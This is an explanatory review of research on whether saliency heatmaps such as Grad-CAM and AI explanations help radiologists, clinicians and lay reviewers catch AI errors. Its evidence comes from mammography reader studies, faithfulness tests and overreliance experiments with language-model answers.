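The heatmap colours the top left and bottom right equally, but only the top left raised the score. Bright spots at the bottom right have zero gradient, so they don't affect this model's score. The heatmap doesn't show this difference because it averages the gradients.

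Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this flaw in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient, as in the last row of the table. They prove that it colours only places that raised the score, provided the network calculates the score as a weighted sum of the final feature maps. Some popular designs, including standard ResNets, average each feature map before calculating the score. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps.

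### False alarms and missed cancers

A heatmap can show that a model relies on the wrong features. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image-search results to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Draelos and Carin mention a medical model that learned a similar shortcut, predicting pneumonia from metal tokens visible on chest X-rays.

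When a heatmap highlights a metal token or a bone, the radiologist has good reason to distrust the alarm. But such clues are probably uncommon in mammography, where false alarms often fall on tissue that does look suspicious, as in the Nottingham experiment. The location of the highlight then gives the radiologist no reason to reject the alarm.

A heatmap can also highlight an irrelevant area that the model didn't use. On chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM sometimes coloured the heart or the body wall for an abnormality in the lungs. HiResCAM, applied to the same model and scan, coloured the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM version might have rejected a correct finding because the model seemed to have used the wrong organ.

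Missed cancers are harder to spot because of how Grad-CAM calculates the colour. If none of the filters responds to the cancer, the feature maps are close to zero there, and the area stays blank whatever the weights are. If the filters do respond but the model counts the pattern as evidence against cancer, the weighted total is negative and Grad-CAM sets it to zero, which also leaves the area blank. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the gradients to show evidence against an answer. This might reveal a cancer in the second case, but the area would still be blank in the first.

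A healthy breast should also produce a blank heatmap. *Different BI-RADS breast cancer diagnosis using MobileNetV1 and vision transformer* reports little colour on normal mammograms and calls this appropriate. However, the heatmap could look just as blank if the model has mistaken a cancer for normal tissue.

A bright patch also doesn't necessarily mean that the model found strong evidence. Programs usually rescale each heatmap so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which can make a weak response look as strong as any other. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "dog" still highlighted the dog. A heatmap for "cancer" could likewise highlight a cancer even when the model's output was "no cancer".

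### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. It is easy to mistake a plausible heatmap for a faithful one. The BI-RADS paper, for instance, treats the match between its heatmaps and radiologists' annotations as proof that the model relies on medically relevant patterns, but this follows only if the heatmaps are faithful.

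In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of faithfulness. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

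Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", even though a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same outline.

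This result casts doubt on some of the early evidence for heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks using only their heatmaps, on pictures that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured the more accurate network, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Because both methods later failed the scrambling test, the workers may have been responding partly to how the heatmaps looked rather than to what the networks had learned.

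Later work showed that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Researchers still use the original test, sometimes to support claims it can't establish. Passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, and a method could turn those weights into a meaningless pattern and still pass. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers (2025)* reports that scrambling changed its heatmaps and concludes that they highlight what the model really sees.

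Grad-CAM itself passes but isn't fully faithful. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network in which the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the answer. They gave it pictures of two animals of the same kind, one mostly in that blind area, and measured how much of the heatmap's strength fell there. On their scale, a faithful heatmap would score 0% and an evenly coloured one about 49%. Grad-CAM scored about 22%, the variant Grad-CAM++ about 29%, and another variant, Eigen-CAM, over 50%. HiResCAM scored 0%, but it also left blank a large area that the network could use.

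Another way to test faithfulness is to cover parts of the image and see how much the model's score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's colours and the changes in score was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was higher than for the older methods they tried, but still weak.

### Does the brightest point fall on the cancer?

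Few researchers have tested mammography heatmaps, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review by Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026). Of its 14 studies, five offered only examples that looked convincing. The other nine measured the quality of the explanations; seven used only their own data, and two used both their own data and data from elsewhere. None tested whether the explanations changed radiologists' performance. The review excluded conference papers and its searches found only 54 records, so it may have missed some work.

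The most direct test in the review is the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls on the lesion. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) used it in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*. They trained a ResNet50 network on mammograms from 2,244 women and tested it on another 748, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists drew boxes around the cancers, and the researchers counted a hit if the brightest point was inside a box or within 15 pixels of it.

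The model detected 69% of the cancers. We can use that figure and the published scores to estimate how often the heatmap's brightest point fell on the cancers the model missed.

| Share of heatmaps with the brightest point on the cancer | All cancers | Cancers the model detected | Cancers the model missed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.41 | about 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.30 | 0.31 | about 0.3 |
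| Eigen-CAM | 0.35 | 0.36 | about 0.3 |

The heatmap's brightest point was on the cancer about as often when the model missed it as when the model detected it. A reader therefore can't infer much from the point's position about whether the model detected the cancer. A reader who inspected the brightest point on every mammogram would look at some of the missed cancers, but also at a harmless spot on nearly every normal mammogram. Radiologists had the same problem with CAD's false marks.

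Even when the model was right, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was outside the cancer in about 59% of cases. A radiologist who checked only that point could find nothing wrong there and dismiss a correct warning.

A better system might score higher. This model missed far more cancers than good commercial software does, and the researchers had shrunk the images to 512 by 512 pixels. *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning* used heatmaps designed for mammography, and its pointing scores were 0.56 and 0.64, according to the review. Results can be worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none accurately marked the core of the lesion.

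A faithful heatmap can still get a low pointing score, however. Draelos and Carin give the example of a model that recognizes boats by the water around them. A faithful heatmap would colour the water and score badly, but the fault would lie with the model. They argue that researchers should never judge an explanation's correctness by its overlap with the object, because this assumes that the model used the object.

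Their own results support this argument. They compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on two networks for which they had proved HiResCAM exact, and Grad-CAM's less faithful heatmaps looked more plausible. Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped slightly more with the objects in the photographs (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, 29.4% against 28.9% on the other), and online workers judged them more focused on the object for most types of object. Grad-CAM seems to have covered more of the object because it spread the colour beyond the places the model used.

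Grad-CAM may have scored low in Cerekci's experiment because the model relied on tissue outside the boxes. The coarse grid may also have lowered the score. A standard ResNet50 reduces a 512-pixel image to 16 by 16 cells, so on a breast 20 cm high each cell would be more than a centimetre across, while some calcifications are smaller than a millimetre. The averaging flaw probably didn't cause the low score, because the researchers seem to have kept the part of ResNet50 that makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM identical.

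The boxes are also an imperfect standard. Pesapane and colleagues point out that some signs of cancer, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, have no clear outline. They add that tissue with no lesion yet may still help a model predict cancer several years ahead.

### Models built to be interpretable

Some researchers respond to these problems by building the explanation into the model instead of adding a heatmap afterwards. Six of the 14 studies in the review took this approach. One of the models, AsymMirai, predicts a woman's cancer risk from local differences between her left and right breasts, so a radiologist can compare the same two areas.

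Another, IAIA-BL, classifies breast masses by their margins. The user supplies the part of a mammogram that contains a mass, and the model compares it with typical masses from its training images. It uses the closest matches to score the margin on three types: circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated. It then calculates the likelihood of cancer from those scores. A spiculated margin raises the likelihood, and a circumscribed one lowers it.

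A radiologist can compare the model's description of a mass's margin with the image. If the model calls a spiculated mass circumscribed, the radiologist can tell which step went wrong.

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested IAIA-BL on mammograms from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells CAD software. They compared it with VGG-16, an ordinary network trained on the same Duke University images. To see whether each model used the mass or the background, they measured how much of its strong activation fell inside a box around the mass.

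| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL: activation inside the box | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM: activation inside the box | 64% | 72% | 16% |
| IAIA-BL: AUC for type of margin | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| VGG-16: AUC for type of margin | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

IAIA-BL continued to use the mass at all three sites, but it became much worse at classifying the margin. For indistinct margins at Emory, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A model can use the right part of the image and still be wrong. A faithful heatmap would not reveal that mistake, although the margin type reported by the model might.

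The focus was probably less stable, and the drop in accuracy smaller, than measured. The boxes at Emory were looser than those at Duke, which made it easier for activation to fall inside them. Radiologists also often disagree about margins, and one radiologist labelled all the Duke images, while several labelled the others.

Interpretability did not make the model more accurate at a new hospital. With thresholds set on the Duke images, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 each detected 26 of the 27 malignant cases at Emory, but IAIA-BL misclassified 65 of the 76 benign cases as malignant, compared with 43 for VGG-16. Moffett and colleagues hope that the visible reasoning will help experts find such faults, but they did not test whether radiologists notice when the model gives the wrong margin. IAIA-BL can't reveal a cancer that nobody has noticed, because someone must mark the mass before the model can assess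 it.

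## Do reviewers who are shown heatmaps catch more errors?

Heatmaps may help reviewers catch a few more errors, but the evidence for a large benefit is weak. In a large American trial, heatmaps restored little of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using a biased model. In a small study in Milan, breast radiologists followed wrong advice half as often when they saw heatmaps. However, the researchers had created the wrong advice by altering the model's output, so the heatmaps may have given the radiologists clues to the original answer.

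### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

The largest experiment to compare the same wrong advice with and without heatmaps ran in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

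The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. They were randomly assigned, 226 to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) |
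|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps might therefore have slightly reduced accuracy, or they might have recovered up to nearly two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost, but the trial rules out a full recovery.

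This was a favourable test for heatmaps, because they highlighted something irrelevant and the clinicians could also check the prediction against symptoms and laboratory results. The clinicians still did much worse with the biased model than with no AI. Perhaps they didn't know what a misplaced highlight meant, or didn't realize that a model could be biased in this way.

The 61.7% and 63.9% are not catch rates, because clinicians judged three possible causes for each patient, and a biased model could still be right about some of them. The catch rate on the diagnoses the model got wrong could be much lower.

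The average effect depends on how often the model is biased. If a share *m* of its predictions are biased and the rest are like the standard model's, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is 2.9 × (1 − *m*) − 11.3 × *m*. This reaches zero when *m* is about 20%, compared with about 33% with heatmaps. A hospital could therefore see better average results with heatmaps while its clinicians still lost nine points of accuracy whenever the model was biased.

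### Six radiologists in Milan

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists read first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category on a scale like BI-RADS, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The readings were at least a month apart.

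The researchers changed 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists and left the other 140 unchanged. A one-category change is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

Some suggestions appeared before the radiologist had made a decision, and the researchers counted following an altered one as automation bias. Others appeared only after a first reading. If the radiologist then abandoned a correct first impression for an altered suggestion, the researchers counted it as anchoring.

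| Response to altered advice | AI without heatmaps | AI with heatmaps | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.56 (0.44 to 0.71) |
| Gave up a correct first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78) |

Without heatmaps, the two rates are almost the same, so making a first reading seems to have given little protection. It may have given even less than the table suggests. The denominator of 180 is six radiologists each reading 30 altered cases, so it apparently includes cases where the first reading was already wrong and there was no correct answer to give up. Among correct first readings alone, the share that radiologists changed to a wrong answer after seeing the advice must have been above 33.9%.

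Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed the altered advice most often, in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. With heatmaps, the figure for the least experienced fell to 20.0%. The most experienced still made a biased decision in about one altered case in six. Each percentage comes from two people and 60 readings, so the 12-point gap without heatmaps amounts to seven readings.

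On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI suggestions and heatmaps together. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain they would have made with the suggestions alone.

### Did the heatmaps cause the improvement?

Every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last session, on mammograms they had already read twice. Memory and practice could have made them surer of their own judgement. The sessions were at least a month apart, so they probably didn't remember many of the 200 cases, but they could easily have remembered how reliable the AI seemed. By the third session, each had seen 200 of its suggestions, 60 of them altered. A radiologist who kept finding the suggestions a category too high or too low would reasonably trust the AI less the next time, with or without a heatmap.

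Automation bias and anchoring both fell by about half, as expected if the radiologists had become more sceptical in general. But an informative heatmap could also have had this effect. The radiologists' responses to correct suggestions would be better evidence, because general scepticism would make them reject more of those too. Including a group that saw the AI without heatmaps in both later sessions would have directly tested whether the heatmaps caused the improvement.

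The source of the heatmaps matters at least as much as the order. AuntMinnieEurope describes a change to the suggested categories but none to the heatmaps. Grad-CAM calculates its colours from the model's own score, so the heatmaps probably reflected the model's original output, although this is an inference from how Grad-CAM is normally used.

Suppose the model rated a mass as category 4 (suspicious) and coloured it brightly, and the researchers then changed the category to 3 (probably benign). The radiologist would see the lower rating beside a bright patch on the mass, and that mismatch would be a clue to the model's original answer. If the model had underrated the mass on its own, the heatmap would come from the same mistaken analysis and might show nothing there.

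A heatmap can also show a bright patch in the right place when the AI makes an error, as in the pointing test by Cerekci and colleagues. But a radiologist who also sees such patches on normal mammograms can't tell which ones to take seriously.

Pesapane's group could check this explanation with its existing data. If the heatmaps revealed the original answer, they should have helped most when the researchers had lowered the category of a clearly visible cancer, and less when the researchers had raised the category of a harmless spot, because a bright patch fits a raised category. The 140 unaltered suggestions presumably also include some of the model's own mistakes, each with a heatmap from the same mistaken output. Radiologists' responses to those would be better evidence than their responses to the altered cases.

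The adjusted effects are also smaller than the raw ones. The raw counts give odds ratios of about 0.38 for automation bias and 0.41 for anchoring, both further from 1 than the adjusted figures. With heatmaps, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the automation bias rate from 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. Anchoring would fall from 33.9% to about 24%. These conversions are approximate, but they suggest that the rates fall by closer to a third than a half once the statistical model allows for other differences.

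It is also unclear how many of the followed suggestions did any harm. Radiologists often differ by one category on the same mammogram, so some of the 65 readings that matched the altered advice would probably have matched it without AI. The researchers could estimate how many by counting how often each radiologist had already chosen the category in the unaided session that the altered advice later suggested. Some alterations, such as a change from category 4 to 5, would not change the woman's next step.

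Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their study took place at a single centre and included far more cancers and AI errors than radiologists see in practice. They say it shows that the bias exists and that a display can change it, but they don't offer its rates as estimates for routine screening. Pesapane has since warned radiologists in training that a saliency map can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He advises them to treat it as a reason to look again and never as reassurance.

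### Annotations when the advice is always right

Several other experiments appear to support explanations, but some could not have detected a problem with wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studied 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, of whom 106 were radiologists and 117 practised internal or emergency medicine. They reviewed chest X-rays, each with written findings and a proposed diagnosis that the researchers attributed either to an AI or to an experienced radiologist. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on.

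A senior radiologist had written the advice and drawn the arrows, and six other radiologists had checked them. The arrows were therefore close to the best possible overlay, with none of Grad-CAM's coarseness or misplaced colour. With arrows, accuracy rose by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differed, although the title emphasizes the benefit to non-specialists. The radiologists had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them considerably too.

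All of the advice was correct, so physicians were scored as accurate whenever they agreed with it. The arrows could raise that score by helping physicians see the disease or merely by making the advice more persuasive. If they only made the advice more persuasive, they would lower physicians' accuracy whenever the advice was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because, with just eight cases, a wrong suggestion might have led participants to dismiss the adviser as incompetent. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice, and the researchers expect that these participants would have failed too.

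*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 radiography experiment in which Prinster and colleagues compared local and global explanations. Local explanations, such as heatmaps and marks, point to features of the image at hand, while global ones refer to typical examples of a condition. Radiologists were more accurate with local explanations and more receptive to the AI's recommendations. This receptiveness helps when the recommendation is right, but it could make a wrong one harder to reject.

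Trust also doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined how different levels of explanation affect trust, diagnostic performance and mental effort in breast cancer care. But trust and average performance can both rise while reviewers catch fewer errors. Clinicians' own reports of trust may also be misleading, because some express scepticism about AI advice and follow it anyway.

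The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of its studies (15.7%). One was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust. In another, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and part of it could come from practice, because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in the same order as the Milan radiologists.

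### The same explanation on right and wrong advice

An explanation can make reviewers agree with the AI more often whether or not it is right, or it can help them tell good advice from bad. The first effect improves accuracy when the advice is right and reduces it when the advice is wrong. Only the second would improve accuracy in both cases.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures the two effects separately, though with written explanations instead of heatmaps. When the advice was right, participants followed it 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one (p = 0.007). When it was wrong, they corrected it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with explanations raising the catch rate by up to about four points or lowering it by up to eight or nine.

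The experimenters caution against concluding that explanations helped participants recognize correct advice. The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the explanations may just have made the AI more persuasive. They would still raise average accuracy as long as the advice was right at least a third of the time, because the gain of 4.7 points on right advice is about twice the loss of 2.3 points on wrong advice.

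| Change in accuracy from adding an explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| American trial, heatmaps | +1.5 points | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations | +4.7 points | −2.3 points (not significant) |
| Gaube and colleagues, arrows, non-specialists | +5.7 points | Not tested |
| Gaube and colleagues, arrows, radiologists | +3.4 points (not significant) | Not tested |

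For the American trial, "right" means the standard model and "wrong" means the biased one. Both changes in this trial are positive, as expected if heatmaps helped clinicians tell the two models apart, but the figure for the biased model is too uncertain to show that they did.

The other direct test in mammography is a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. Groups of radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that came with no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one that included a heatmap. The groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they made. The radiologists gave the correct diagnosis 78% of the time after consulting a correct suggestion and 28% of the time after consulting an incorrect one. Their errors tended to match the suggestion in both direction and size on the BI-RADS scale.

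The radiologists in this study made little use of the numerical explanations but often consulted the heatmap, in many cases before they looked at the AI's suggestion. It is therefore hard to blame the lack of a clear benefit on radiologists ignoring the heatmap. A pilot study can easily miss a modest effect, but a benefit as large as the one in Milan should have been easier to detect.

Two newer experiments with marked-up images give partial answers. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every case in three sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations. The order was random, which avoids the main weakness of the Milan study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil,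 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the advice was wrong in 20% of cases.

Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. In the abstract, the researchers report no similar drop in how often participants accepted wrong advice, and they call for remedies that go beyond current explanation methods. They also found that rejecting correct advice reduced performance more than accepting wrong advice did.

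That last finding is compatible with a low catch rate. With 50 cases and 20% wrong advice, a participant sees 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. Rejecting 10% of the correct predictions adds four mistakes, and so does accepting 40% of the wrong ones. An explanation that only made participants reject fewer correct predictions could improve the overall score considerably without helping them catch more wrong ones.

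The other experiment, on dental X-rays, suggests that annotations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026), 60 dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss between the roots of teeth. They were randomly assigned to work without AI, with visual annotations or with written recommendations. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with annotations and 84.4% with written recommendations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But students who saw annotations agreed significantly more with wrong advice on certain difficult teeth. This is weak evidence, because a few of many comparisons will look striking by chance.

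### What could explain the disagreement

The American and Milan results are closer than they look, and heatmaps may have had a modest benefit in both settings. In Milan, heatmaps roughly halved how often reviewers followed altered advice. If they had also halved the harm from the biased model in the American trial, they would have recovered about 5.7 points of accuracy, which is within that trial's confidence interval. A reduction of one-third, closer to Milan's adjusted result, would have recovered 3.8 points, not far from the 2.3 that the trial measured. The two scales aren't equivalent, since the American trial measured accuracy over three diagnoses and Milan measured the rate of following altered advice.

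Expertise is the most obvious remaining difference. Breast radiologists specialise in reading mammograms, while hospital clinicians have less training in reading images and rely on many kinds of information. Specialists may therefore be better at noticing when a highlighted area conflicts with a suggested diagnosis. But in Milan the least experienced radiologists benefited most, and in the mammography pilot even radiologists made no fewer errors with heatmaps.

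Research on skin disease also suggests that explanations do not always help experts. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment by Xuhai Xu and colleagues that tested heatmaps, similar images and explanations from a language model. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, but they performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Lay people became more accurate with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations made them more confident even when the AI was wrong.

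Familiarity with the AI could matter more than professional expertise. The American clinicians saw only six predictions, three from each model, so they had little chance to learn what the biased model tended to get wrong. The Milan radiologists had already seen 200 suggestions before they were shown heatmaps. This could have trained them, even if nobody told them which suggestions were wrong. In the American trial, clinicians with and without heatmaps had seen the same number of cases, so neither practice nor growing distrust can explain the difference between the two groups.

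The type of error is probably the most important difference. In the American trial, the heatmap showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, and a clinician had to recognize this and discount the prediction. In Milan, the heatmap probably came from an output that was often better than the altered category suggested beside it, so a radiologist could do well by trusting the heatmap over the suggested category. This is easier than finding a fault in the model's reasoning, but it works only if the heatmap is more reliable than the suggestion.

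A cancer that the model missed is harder for reviewers to catch than an error where the heatmap highlights an irrelevant clue or a patch that contradicts the model's answer, because the heatmap may show neither.

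## Do people checking AI-written text and code show the same pattern?

They mostly do. When a language model explains its answers, people checking them tend to accept more of both the right and the wrong ones, much as radiologists tend to follow an AI's suggestion whether or not it is correct. Outside evidence seems to work better than the AI's own arguments. In two experiments from 2025, people who saw links or quotations from web pages did no worse on the AI's errors, and in one experiment they did better.

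### How checking text differs from reading a mammogram

When people check AI-written text or code, a display that points to the faulty passage may not be enough, because the reviewer still needs a way to tell that it is faulty. Most of what a mammogram reader needs is on the screen, but someone checking a written answer often has to look elsewhere for proof. The error could be anywhere in the answer, and it could be a false date, a bad inference or a missing important fact. A bug in a program may involve a code library that the reviewer has never used.

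Reviewers of text may also be unable to solve the task themselves. Screening readers working without software found more than half of the cancers that the software missed, but lay people do much worse on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared over 420 online participants with the language model GPT-5-mini on tasks including questions about science, long documents and deceptive behaviour. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong. People correctly answered some of these, amounting to 8.9% of all questions, so unaided people would have caught about 29% of the model's errors. Experts might do much better, but with reviewers like these, a low catch rate may have little to do with the display.

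### When checking is cheaper than solving

The leading account of when explanations help grew out of a study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

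Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that this overreliance is a choice about effort and not a fixed weakness. A reviewer can solve the task, check the AI's explanation, or just accept the answer, which takes no effort. In a reading test, following the explanation takes about as much work as reading the passage, so many people will do neither. An explanation should help only if it makes checking much cheaper than solving. Roughly, checking is worthwhile when

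chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting it > cost of checking

The researchers tested this on 731 people with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. On small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the route reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow and didn't help. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after the AI crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

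People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, thorough checking is worth about 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, made the claim more general. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, as a route drawn through a maze does. They sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together beat either one alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably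 knowing the results.

Some answers are also easier to verify than others. One valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every route. This difference may be one reason screening readers catch false alarms more easily than missed cancers.

The account may not apply to text, mainly because the maze experiments made errors visible. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. A written explanation can be wrong without a visible flaw, and Fok and Weld themselves think that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify.

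### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations on 308 people. Participants answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw a language model's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

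| Participants' accuracy | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The right-hand column shows catch rates. They are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Explanations raised accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about five points when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right at least 30% of the time.

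Sources helped in both columns, and helped more when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because participants opened a link only about 28% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, they opened links slightly less often and lost most of the sources' benefit when the AI was wrong. All the links led to real, relevant pages that seemed mostly accurate, so sources might help less in products with poorer citations.

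People may also check less than they think. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Many did not check when little depended on the answer, as predicted by the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the sources they are given, even where explanations and links reduce overreliance.

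Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Such a contradiction is the closest equivalent in text to a route through a wall. Participants rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contained one. They did worst with the other nine explanations, which were wrong but consistent.

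Experiments from 2026 suggest the same pattern. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's answer was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong (p = 0.21). The questions the model got right were only 38% of the total but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall gain. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

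*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document: the whole PDF, passages that a search program retrieved from it, and an explanation from a language model. People worked faster with passages or explanations than with the PDF, but those given explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. For complicated checks, people may still be most accurate with the whole document. These results limit the cost-of-checking account, since an explanation can save reviewers time without helping them verify the answer.

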